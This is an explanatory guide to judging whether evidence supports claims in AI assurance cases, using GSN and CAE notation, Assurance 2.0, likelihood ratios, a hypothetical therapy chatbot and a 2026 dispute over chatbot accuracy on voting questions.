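# How to judge whether evidence supports a claim in an AI assurance case

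## What an assurance case is, and the chatbot whose evidence did not fit

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety, but the property can also be fairness, security, explainability or accessibility. The nuclear, oil and aviation industries have used assurance cases for decades, and AI developers adopted them more recently. In every case, a developer presents the argument and an assessor judges it. The assessor may be a regulator, an auditor or a customer deciding whether to buy. Much of the assessor's work is checking, point by point, whether a piece of evidence justifies the claim directly above it in the argument.

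*Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022), a report from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, gives a small example in which it is doubtful whether the evidence supports the claim. An organisation is considering an AI chatbot to give therapeutic support to service members returning from deployment. The technology is new and largely untested, so the organisation asks the developer why it should license this system instead of paying for ordinary talk therapy, why the virtual assistant has a female avatar, and how the developer checked that it works clinically for different subgroups. The scenario is hypothetical but not far-fetched, since a note in the web version of the chapter, the Alan Turing Institute's *Presenting Trustworthy Assurance*, cites a 2017 paper by Lucas and colleagues on virtual human interviewers and the reporting of mental health symptoms.

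The developer hands over part of an assurance case. Claim C2 is that the chatbot "is an accessible form of alternative for service members", meaning those "who do not wish to speak with a human therapist". The evidential claim beneath it, EC1, is that a random sample of service members compared several virtual avatars and that "the majority rated 'Lisa' as the most 'friendly and realistic'". The document beneath EC1, labelled EA1, contains the study's results. The diagram below shows this fragment and marks a gap that is not marked in the original figure.

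```
C2    PARENT CLAIM
      The chatbot is an accessible alternative for service
      members unwilling to speak with a human therapist
        ^
        |   supports?   (warrant: none stated)
        |
EC1   MEASURED CLAIM
      Most of the service members sampled rated "Lisa"
      the most "friendly and realistic" avatar
        ^
        |   reports
        |
EA1   EVIDENCE
      Results of evaluative study
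```

C2 is the parent claim, which the developer offers the evidence to support. EC1 is a measured claim, meaning that it states what the evidence literally shows. The developer has not given a warrant, which would be the reason why EC1, if true, supports C2.

Burr and Powell describe two objections the organisation might raise. It might accept EC1 as a reasonable claim but hold that it is not enough on its own to show that the chatbot is an accessible alternative to human-led therapy. Or it might hold that EC1 is not a reasonable choice, because ratings of how friendly and realistic the avatar is are irrelevant to whether the therapy is accessible. Which objection is right depends a good deal on what "accessible" means.

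Both objections concern only the step from EC1 up to C2, so the disagreement remains even if the organisation grants that the sample was random and that Lisa won. A developer who faces the first objection keeps the ratings and adds to them, while one who faces the second does not yet have any evidence for C2.

### Where the method comes from

The method began in safety engineering, and its history explains why the argument came to matter as much as the evidence. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces it to the UK nuclear industry, which has used safety cases for plant design since the 1950s, following the Windscale accident of 1957. Legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create risks be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations set goals instead of prescribing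 methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, although the disaster probably changed the industry in other ways too.

The early nuclear cases were narratives about a design and the thinking behind it. This style became a problem in the late 1970s, when the UK considered adopting an American reactor whose safety-critical shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computer systems into it, so they developed the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. Most authors still wrote the argument as continuous prose, and reviewers struggled to find it. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid,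 whom Rushby quotes, reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument, so that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader".

This difficulty led to two graphical notations. Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument and on a branch of software engineering that organises requirements as a hierarchy of goals. *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a REF case study of the university's research impact, records that industrial partners such as Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace at first used GSN only in trials and pilot projects. The firm Adelard developed the other notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE). The two look different, but Rushby thinks the more substantial difference is that CAE puts more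 weight on the written justification for each step, while GSN puts more on the overall structure.

Both notations address a weakness in older forms of assurance. A conventional standard specifies what evidence the developer must produce, but not why. For example, DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and, as Rushby points out, gives no explicit rationale for them. This has worked well for aircraft, where a long safety record makes up for the lack of an argument. A new kind of system has no such record, so its developer has to explain why its evidence should be enough.

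AI systems are an obvious case of this. Burr and Powell adapt GSN into a simpler method, Trustworthy Assurance, and extend it from safety to ethical goals. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) applies a later version of the method to a computer model of air traffic. Work on the most capable general-purpose models also involves safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

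Assurance cases are harder to build for ethical goals than for safety. Safety engineers have extensive guidance on which claims a safety case must establish, and established techniques for producing the evidence. Someone arguing that a therapy chatbot is accessible has much less of both, which may partly explain how a survey about avatars could be used as evidence for that claim.

### The parts of a case

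The chatbot example is only a small part of a larger assurance case, so the components are easier to see in another of Burr and Powell's examples. A betting company uses an algorithm to predict which customers are problem gamblers and wants to show that it can explain these predictions to the people concerned.

The *goal claim*, at the top of the case, states the property that the whole case has to establish. Here it is that the company can explain to all users of the platform how the system makes its prediction. A goal claim is usually too broad to test directly. "Explainable", for instance, leaves open whether the explanation is meant for experts or lay people. *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, the Alan Turing Institute's training module on the method, uses this example to explain why the next layer down is needed.

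*Context* specifies the setting in which the claim is supposed to hold. The betting platform is open only to verified users over 18, so the company does not have to show that a child could follow the explanation. The same training module contrasts an AI system that patients use at home through a phone app with one that trained staff use in a hospital. Identical goal claims would need different evidence in the two settings.

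*Property claims* break the goal into more specific statements about the system or the project that built it. The betting company's two property claims are that it presents plain-language explanations to users and that independent auditors review more technical ones. C2 in the chatbot case is also a property claim, though the figure does not show the goal above it.

*Evidence* is the material that the case ultimately rests on, such as test results, survey findings, design documents and records of work done. Burr and Powell distinguish the document from the evidential claim, which states what the document is supposed to show. This is useful because a developer can misdescribe a good document.

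The remaining part, the *warrant*, is the one most often missing. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, makes it central in *Annexe 5*, where arguments provide warrants by connecting a claimed property to a body of evidence. In its example, a developer claims that a system is sufficiently robust and supports this by saying that training included deliberately difficult examples. The reader still has to work out why such training should make the system robust *enough*.

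The notations do not require authors to write the warrant down. An earlier account of the Turing approach, *Ethical Assurance* (2021), listed "argument (warrant)" among the five elements of a case, but the table of elements in the 2022 report has no entry for it. Core GSN has a "strategy" element for the reasoning between a claim and the claims below it, but its rules do not allow one between a claim and its evidence. An author can attach a note of justification to the claim, but need not. The argument element is optional in CAE. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* permits a direct link where the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well.

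The chatbot's developer could have written a warrant such as "Service members avoid therapy partly because they find it hard to talk to a stranger, and a friendly, realistic avatar makes talking easier." An assessor could then ask whether service members do avoid therapy for that reason, whether a preference among avatars shows that any of them makes talking easier, and what other obstacles there are. Without the warrant, the assessor has to guess at the reasoning before criticising it.

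### Relevant, sufficient and reasonable

Burr and Powell conclude from the chatbot example that it is hard to determine what counts as "relevant, sufficient, and reasonable". They do not define the three words there, and their everyday meanings overlap. An assessor needs to distinguish them because evidence can meet one criterion and fail another.

Evidence is *relevant* if it should change, even slightly, how likely an assessor thinks the parent claim is. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a project team that claims to respect users' privacy and shows that it collects as little personal data as possible. This evidence is clearly relevant but insufficient, since an app could collect no personal data and still intrude on its users by constantly sending them notifications.

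Evidence is *sufficient* if it covers the whole parent claim strongly enough for the decision at hand. A large amount of evidence can look sufficient when it is not. Suppose a test report shows a pass for every requirement a piece of software has to meet, but the tests were run on the previous version. The report's coverage is complete, but its relevance is in doubt, and more tests of the old version will not help until somebody shows that the changes between versions do not matter. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), the reference document for GSN, uses test evidence from an earlier version as an example of how subtle a failure of relevance can be.

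Evidence is *reasonable* if a competent and properly informed assessor could accept it as grounds for the parent claim. To be properly informed, the assessor needs to know how the evidence was produced. Suppose the chatbot's developer ran a trial with service members of every relevant kind, and the report shows that nearly all of them could use the system without help. Taken at face value, the report is relevant and may well be sufficient. But if the assessor learns that the developer left out everyone who gave up in the first five minutes, relying on the report is no longer reasonable.

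The two objections to the avatar ratings suggest how the tests are related. According to the first, EC1 is reasonable but not sufficient, which implies that evidence can pass the first test and fail the second. According to the second, EC1 is not reasonable because it is not relevant, which implies that evidence must be relevant to be reasonable. But there are competing readings of "reasonable", and Burr and Powell tie the standing of a claim partly to whether the people evaluating the case accept it.

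### Why a diagram cannot settle the matter

Even a clear diagram would not resolve the dispute over the chatbot. By drawing a line in GSN from a claim to an item of evidence, the developer asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. The developer can draw that line whether or not the evidence is sufficient. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which wrote the GSN standard, warns that using the notation to set out an argument "does not establish the truth of that argument" and leaves it to the reader to decide whether the support is adequate.

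Software can check a diagram for claims with nothing beneath them, circular arguments and links of a forbidden type. The chatbot fragment would pass all these checks because it has a claim, an evidential claim and a document, joined in the right order. So would a fragment in which "the sky is blue" supports "the system is safe", the Working Group's extreme example of irrelevance. A program that examines only the form of an argument cannot distinguish either fragment from a good argument.

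The Working Group describes a common error in GSN diagrams that it calls the "leap of faith", where the gap between a claim and its support is too wide for a reader to follow. In one of its examples, the claim that an industrial press is acceptably safe rests directly on the fact that a cage surrounds the motor and drive belts. The remedy is to insert an intermediate claim that the cage deals with the hazard of trapped hands. The chatbot fragment would also be improved by an intermediate claim, that an unappealing avatar would deter service members from using the chatbot. But this would only expose the gap, and the developer would then need evidence for the new claim, which the ratings do not supply.

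More formal methods do not remove the difficulty. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, define a case as "supported" when every item of evidence is adequate for the claim it is attached to and every step from lower claims to a higher one is sound. Sometimes the soundness of a step can be proved. If event *a* always precedes event *c*, and *c* always precedes *b*, then *a* always precedes *b*. The step from EC1 to C2 must also be sound, but it cannot be proved this way because no rule of logic connects a preference for Lisa with access to therapy. Any connection depends on facts about service members and what keeps them from seeking help.

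Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE framework for frontier AI for the same gap. Its claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument in between. As noted above, CAE allows authors to omit the argument, but only for steps that are straightforward or familiar to the audience. The step from evidence to a claim of *no* risk seems unlikely to qualify.

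Burr and Powell have some hope for argument patterns, which are reusable templates listing the claims that a given goal requires. One such pattern, by Ward and Habli, breaks the interpretability of a machine learning model into the right method, the right context and the right format. A similar pattern for accessibility might have stopped the chatbot's developer from relying on the avatar alone, because the other claims would visibly have lacked evidence. It would help less with the ratings, because someone would still have to decide whether they were evidence for any of those claims. Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted method for measuring how sound an argument of this kind is, so evaluation still depends heavily on judgement.

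## Stating the claim and what the evidence shows

Before judging whether evidence supports a parent claim, an assessor needs a precise statement of both. The claim has to be specific enough that some possible result would count against it, and the evidence needs a plain description without interpretation.

### Making the claim testable

A property claim such as C2 in the chatbot case can be as hard to test as the broad goal claim above it. One remedy in CAE is *concretion*, a step in which the author defines some aspect of the claim more precisely. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use it in their safety argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. For a claim about an AI system, concretion usually means specifying who uses the system, what they do with it, in which setting, compared with what, and how good the result has to be.

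C2 partly does this. It specifies the users (service members who do not wish to speak with a human therapist), and the word "alternative" implies a comparison with therapy. Almost everything else depends on "accessible", which has two common meanings that require different evidence.

In software design, a product is accessible if disabled people can use it. The usual reference is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), whose current version, 2.2, has three conformance levels (A, AA and AAA). The University of Oxford's *Chatbot design checklist* includes conformance to level AA and more specific items, such as support for screen readers, keyboard navigation and voice input, and timeouts that allow for people who need longer to respond. A program can check some of this, such as the contrast between text and background, but it can't check another item on the list, whether people who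 rely on assistive tools have tried the chatbot.

Legal duties overlap with the guidelines but are not identical to them. In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy accessible technology, and its standards incorporate the older WCAG 2.0. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and a clean scan does not prove that they have. A developer therefore has to name the law when claiming legal compliance, and the version and level when claiming conformance to WCAG.

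In healthcare, a service is accessible if the people who need it can get it. That depends on cost, waiting times, and whether the service reaches people who would otherwise receive no care. It also depends on stigma, since some people avoid therapists for fear of what others will think. A chatbot could do well on all of these and still be unusable for a blind service member.

A service can fit one of the two meanings but not the other, because it can be easier to get and still hard to use. In the foreword to Burr and Powell's report, the head of digital at the mental health charity Mind describes the charity's 2021 survey of almost 2,000 people about mental health support that the National Health Service gave by phone or online. More than a third (35%) found the support difficult to use, but 69% appreciated not having to travel and 40% said that waiting times were shorter.

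Accessibility has other meanings too. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks, 2025) proposes it as one of five criteria for mental health chatbots, and defines it as supporting the user's native language where possible and allowing for how well the user understands speech and text. The developer has to state which meanings the claim covers, and the buyer has to check that they are the ones it cares about. An assessor does not have to decide which meaning is correct.

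Here are four subclaims that would make C2 testable. The thresholds are invented, and a real organisation would set its own.

- **A1 (use).** Of service members with a visual, hearing, motor or cognitive impairment, at least 90% can start and finish a session without another person's help, on their own phones and with their usual assistive software. This rate is no more than five percentage points below the rate for other service members.
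- **A2 (cost and waiting).** Of service members who request support at their home base, at least 95% can begin a session within 24 hours at no cost to themselves. The median wait for a therapist at the same bases is at least two weeks longer.
- **A3 (reach).** Among service members who screen positive for a mental health problem after deployment and decline to see a therapist, the share who receive any support within six months is at least ten percentage points higher at bases that offer the chatbot than at similar bases that do not.
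- **A4 (stigma).** Among service members who say they avoid therapists for fear of what colleagues or commanders would think, the share who start a chatbot session within a month of a joint offer exceeds the share who book a therapist by at least 30 percentage points. The chatbot runs under its real privacy terms.

Stating the claim in this form makes it easier to see that a vote among avatars does not measure any of the four subclaims, and that C2 does not cover whether the chatbot helps anyone. Clinical benefit needs a separate claim elsewhere in the case. In Mind's survey, 23% said that their mental health got worse as a result of using remote support.

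Developers are most likely to omit the thresholds. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to guarantee that a machine learning system meets a requirement every time. They recommend defining the acceptable level as clearly as possible and fully justifying any shortfall. They add that this takes expertise in risk as well as in machine learning, because someone has to translate a statistical measure into a level of risk. In A1, for example, a threshold of 90% means accepting that one disabled user in ten may be unable to finish a session. That might be tolerable if a therapist is available down the corridor, but much less so on a remote base. The organisation should set the threshold before it sees any results, because otherwise it will be tempted to choose a figure just below whatever the developer achieved.

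A claim can also be precise and still be the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish requirements that are *well-defined* from requirements that are *complete* and *valid*. "An automated scan of the interface finds no errors" is well-defined and easy to verify, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by accessible. So the developer who replaces C2 with A1 to A4 must also support a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. Here, the sideclaim is that the four subclaims together capture what accessibility means for these service members. The obvious way to support it is to ask some of them what has kept them from getting help. Their answers might well lead to a fifth subclaim, about language or poor internet connections.

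### What the evidence is and what it means

Assurance 2.0, a development of CAE by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, divides the move from evidence to argument into two steps. The author first writes a *measured claim* about what the evidence is, then derives from it a *useful claim* about what the evidence means (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*).

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses software testing to illustrate the difference between a measured claim and a useful one. Engineers write tests from the software's requirements, run them, and record how much of the code the tests execute. The measured claim is that the tests achieved a specified level of coverage. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, such as debugging code that the engineers disabled but left in place. Unreachable code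 is hazardous because a fault could make it reachable, with unpredictable consequences.

The reasoning that connects the two claims is that if the tests exercised every part of the code, every part is reachable. But this holds only for the code on which the engineers measured coverage. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the object code that the machine runs. The two can differ, so full coverage of the source code does not rule out unreachable instructions in the object code. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a sideclaim that the engineers measured coverage on the object code.

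Stating the measured claim separately puts all the interpretation in the second step, from that claim to the useful one, where an assessor can examine it. Bloomfield and Rushby normally set the probability of the measured claim, given the evidence, at 1, because it "should simply state what the evidence is". If an assessor hesitates to accept that value, either the author has included some interpretation in the measured claim or there is a problem with the evidence itself. The assessor can separately use a likelihood ratio to express how strongly the measured claim supports the useful one.

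The same method works for a user study. In an invented example, the chatbot's developer runs a new study and invites 200 service members to try the chatbot. Forty do, and they rate its friendliness at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

| | Software testing | Chatbot ratings (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records of the tests | Invitation list and rating forms |
| Measured claim | The tests achieved the specified coverage | Of 200 service members invited, 40 tried the chatbot and gave it a mean friendliness rating of 4.3 out of 5 |
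| Useful claim | The software contains no unreachable code | Service members who avoid therapists would find the chatbot approachable |
| Sideclaim | The engineers measured coverage on object code | The 40 are similar, in the ways that matter, to service members who avoid therapists |

The study shows only the measured claim in the right-hand column. Shortening it to "service members find the chatbot friendly" would leave out the 160 people who never tried it. The study doesn't show why they didn't. They may have had no need of support, had no time, distrusted the chatbot or been unable to open it. If all 160 had tried it, the average across the 200 could have been anywhere from 1.66, if they all gave the lowest rating, to 4.86, if they all gave the highest. Neither extreme is likely, but the ratings alone don't rule out an average well below 4.3.

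The average also doesn't show how the 40 people's ratings differed. It could come from 28 ratings of 4 and 12 of 5, which would mean everyone was fairly pleased, or from 33 ratings of 5 and 7 ratings of 1, which would mean more than one person in six found the chatbot as unfriendly as the scale allowed. The second result would be worrying for a tool meant for people in distress. A developer who has the forms can report the full distribution without collecting more data, and an assessor should ask for it.

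By this standard, EC1, the original claim about the avatar, is not badly written. It reports the vote without claiming that service members would use the chatbot. It omits the size of the sample and of the majority, but the larger problem is still that a useful claim is missing between EC1 and C2.

### Whether the evidence can be trusted

How far a measured claim can be trusted depends on the record behind it. In Bloomfield and colleagues' expanded pattern, a developer has to support two things: that the evidence purports to demonstrate the claim, and that the evidence is trustworthy. They suggest breaking trustworthiness into attributes such as consistency, traceability and reliability. A developer can support these by pointing to a good process, competent people, adequate security and version-tracking tools. For an AI system, six checks cover most of this.

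| Check | What the assessor needs to know | Questions about the invented ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Who ran the study, who paid for it, and what they stood to gain | Did the developer's own staff collect the ratings? |
| Sample | Who was eligible, how the researchers chose among them, and who dropped out | Where did the 200 names come from? Did anyone start a session and give up before rating it? |
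| Method | The task, the exact questions, the scale and the timing | Did people rate the chatbot after two minutes or after several sessions? |
| Model version | Which release the researchers tested, and on which dates | Is it the release that the organisation would license? |
| Settings | The interface, instructions, data sources and safeguards in use | Were the safeguards for users in crisis switched on? |
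| Grader | Who or what scored the results, and by which criteria | Could people give a low rating anonymously? |

A conflict of interest is a reason to examine evidence more closely, not to discard it. Parks's article, for example, includes a disclosure that all its authors worked for Unmind, whose chatbot Nova is one of the products it discusses. The article's argument that companies should demonstrate the safety of such products may be right, but an assessor who adopted its five criteria would want to know whether someone with no product to sell would have chosen the same ones.

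The grader matters more for AI systems than for most others, because there is often no single right answer for a chatbot to give. Developers increasingly use a second language model to score the answers. Parks notes that this works reliably only if they compare its scores with high-quality human ones and adjust its instructions until the two agree. Human graders' implicit criteria also shift as they see more examples. The record should therefore include the scoring criteria and the grader's instructions as well as the scores. If the user is also simulated in the test conversations, the developer needs to show that the simulated messages represent the range that real users would send.

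### Why the configuration matters

Evaluators often test one configuration of an AI system and draw conclusions about another. A dispute over chatbots' answers to voters before the November 2026 US midterms shows how this can go wrong.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports interim results from a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete searches and had collected 151,872 answers about candidates and voting in 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate factual statement. For Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, the figure was one in three.

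McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the study for NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' responses. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers in an internal test and found them similar.

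The two-step pattern shows what the disagreement is about. The measured claim is that Claude, in the configurations the researchers used, gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions. Anthropic's objection doesn't affect this claim. The useful claim is that voters who ask Claude such questions can expect errors at about that rate, which depends on the sideclaim that the API and the public website produce similar errors. Anthropic questioned the sideclaim, and the nonprofit offered evidence for it.

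Both sides left something out. Anthropic said only that safeguards *may* have been inactive, which does not establish that they were, or that they would have prevented the errors. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. The nonprofit described its comparison as internal, and "comparable" could mean several things. Two sets of answers can read much alike but differ in the one date a voter needs. The nonprofit's position seems somewhat stronger because it made the comparison, but an assessor would want to see how many questions the comparison covered, on which dates, and the error rate on each interface.

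The dates matter because the product was changing. On 15 October, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would direct users to a database maintained by the nonprofit Democracy Works. Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Answers from early and late October could therefore come from different configurations, even on the same interface. With a record labelled only "Claude, October 2026", a reader could not tell them apart or later determine whether the result was out of date.

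The objection was also predictable. In an article that the Las Vegas Sun carried before the 2024 election, an earlier group of testers said they had used developer interfaces, which they conceded do not always give the same answers as the public websites. Their experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta responded that its Llama 2 model was meant for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. Testers who expect this reply can run at least a sample of their questions on the public product and publish both sets of answers.

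Even with the configuration settled, the headline figure depends on what the testers counted. In Gardner's October sample, 5.9% of voting-logistics answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline, which was less than half the share that were outdated or inaccurate. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports a higher figure, 29%, for answers to general questions in English, but this includes incomplete and unclear answers, and ISD judged that 12% could meaningfully mislead. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Quoting the 90% as an error rate would overstate the rate of factual errors by a factor of about two and a half.

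Companies' own figures need the same care. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.01% of US conversations on its consumer app included a request for whom or what to vote for, while 0.51% were about elections or voting. Roughly one in 50 conversations about elections or voting therefore included such a request. Both the 0.01% and the one-in-50 figures are correct, but the one-in-50 figure is more informative about how the chatbot affects voters.

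### When it is honest to narrow a claim

When wording a claim carefully, a developer may be tempted to narrow it until the evidence supports it. "The chatbot is accessible to service members" becomes "the chatbot is accessible to service members who are comfortable with apps", and then "service members who tried the chatbot found it friendly". The last version fits the invented ratings almost perfectly because it is little more than a restatement of the measured claim, but it does not help an organisation decide whether to license the chatbot.

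Narrowing a claim is honest when the system's use is narrowed to match. The betting company in the previous section could leave children out of its claim about explanations because its platform admits only verified adults. The claim's limits should also be easy to find. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, state before presenting their first template that they do not address the broader ethical and legal issues raised by autonomous war-fighting systems.

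Suppose the chatbot's developer tested A3, the subclaim about reach, only on people with smartphones and good internet connections. The developer could restrict A3 to those people, provided the organisation keeps another route to care open for everyone else and the same restriction appears in C2 and every claim above it. The usual abuse is to restrict the claim at the bottom of the case but leave the broad wording at the top, where senior decision-makers will read it. The people left out here are also the people an access claim most needs to cover. According to the foreword to Burr and Powell's report, people who lack internet access or cannot afford data may also be at greater risk of mental health problems.

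It also matters when the developer limits the claim. A limit set before testing describes the product, but a developer who tests first and then drops a group for which the chatbot did badly may be hiding a failure. Narrowing the claim after testing can still be legitimate, since testing is how developers find out where a system does not work. But the case should then include the unfavourable result as the reason for the limit, so that the buyer learns that the chatbot failed for screen-reader users.

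### Where the checking can stop

Each check on the evidence produces more evidence, which might also be wrong. For example, the rating forms support the measured claim, an audit might support the forms, and the auditor's qualifications might support the audit. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive".

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the claim directly above the evidence be a fact about it that the developer and the assessor both accept, even if they can't be certain of it. Any inference from that fact should be set out elsewhere in the case. For the invented ratings, the claim might be that the file contains 40 forms with a mean score of 4.3, which the assessor can confirm by opening the file. That the forms came from 40 different service members is a further claim, which the developer may have to support with the invitation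 list. Where the same doubt affects many items of evidence, such as whether the developer's records are secure against later editing, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest arguing the point once, in a separate branch of the case.

In the dispute over Claude's voting answers, the two sides had not agreed on the facts about the interfaces. More argument about the nonprofit's internal comparison would probably not have settled them. A better way to settle them would have been for both sides to put the same set of questions to the API and the website on the same day and publish the answers in full.

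A developer and an assessor can agree and still be wrong. They may agree too easily if both want the product to launch, and even careful people can make the same mistake. An assessor can reasonably stop checking when the remaining doubt is too small to change the decision, or when an outsider could repeat the check from the published record. The second condition is safer if the assessor has any stake in the result.

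## Judging whether evidence is relevant to the claim

Once the claim and the evidence are both clear, an assessor can test relevance by asking whether the evidence would be less likely if the claim were false. If it would not be, the evidence gives no reason to believe the claim, however carefully the developer gathered it.

To judge whether evidence is relevant, an assessor needs to consider how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. It is easy to consider only one of these. High friendliness ratings may not support the claim that a chatbot is accessible, even though an accessible chatbot would probably get them, because an inaccessible one might also get them from the people who managed to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which only the second likelihood is considered.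 A prosecutor in a child abuse case points out that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do this. If 3% of abused children also rock, the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

### Putting numbers on relevance

The likelihood ratio is P(E | C), the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by P(E | not C), the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1. The odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

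*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses two measures of how far evidence confirms a claim. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Keynes's measure compares the probability of the claim with and without the evidence.

```
Good's measure     =  log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]
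Keynes's measure   =  log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]
```

The logarithm gives irrelevant evidence a score of zero, supporting evidence a positive score and contrary evidence a negative one.

The two cases below are invented. In both, the claim is that the chatbot is accessible, in the sense that it can reach and support service members who avoid therapists. The assessor initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5.

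| | High friendliness ratings | Rise in use of support among people who had avoided care |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the claim is true | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Probability if the claim is false | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.14 | 7 |
| Probability of the claim afterwards | 0.53 | 0.875 |
| Good's measure (base 10) | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Keynes's measure (base 10) | 0.03 | 0.24 |

For the ratings, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 if it is false, so the claim's new probability is 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53. The same steps for the rise in use give 0.35 / 0.40, or 0.875. If the claim is true, the ratings are more probable than the rise in use, but they barely support the claim because they are almost as probable if it is false. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) therefore advises looking for evidence that would be surprising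 if the claim were false.

Keynes's measure depends on the assessor's starting point. Someone who already gave the claim a probability of 0.9 would move to 0.98 on learning of the rise in use, which scores only 0.04 on Keynes's measure but still 0.85 on Good's. Keynes's measure also can't exceed 0.30 from a starting point of 0.5, even if the evidence proves the claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an expert moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), and the score is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm" although it is close to that maximum. Good's measure for the same change is 0.95. Good's measure therefore seems better for a dispute between a developer and an assessor, who may disagree about the chatbot but still agree on how probable a result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

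Keynes's measure does have one practical advantage, which is that assessors can use it to check their probability estimates. By Bayes' theorem, P(C | E) / P(C) must equal P(E | C) / P(E). For the ratings, both fractions come to 1.07. If an assessor estimates the four probabilities separately and the fractions differ, at least one estimate is wrong.

However, no measure protects against a badly worded claim. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about claims that join several statements together, using the example of a card drawn from a deck. If we learn that the card is an ace, the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, but the probability that it is red is still one half, even though the ace of hearts is red. Similarly, if C2 were that the chatbot is a "friendly and accessible" alternative, the ratings would raise its probability by supporting "friendly", even if they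 had no bearing on "accessible", so each part of such a claim needs its own evidence.

### Ratings from the people who got in

Only people with access to the chatbot could rate it, which is why the figure in the table is as high as 0.7 even though the chatbot fails to reach people.

Suppose two bases each have 200 service members who avoid therapists. At the northern base, 190 of them can use the chatbot. At the southern base, only 40 can, because it requires a login that most of them never received. The average rating among users is 4.3 at both bases. An assessor who sees only this rating can't tell which base it came from, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a larger sample of users would not change it.

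Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Its records covered only planes that had returned. They showed 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald instead recommended armour where there were no holes, because planes hit in those places had tended not to come back. In the terms of the previous section, the measured claim was wrong, because the records showed where a plane could survive the most damage, not where planes took the most.

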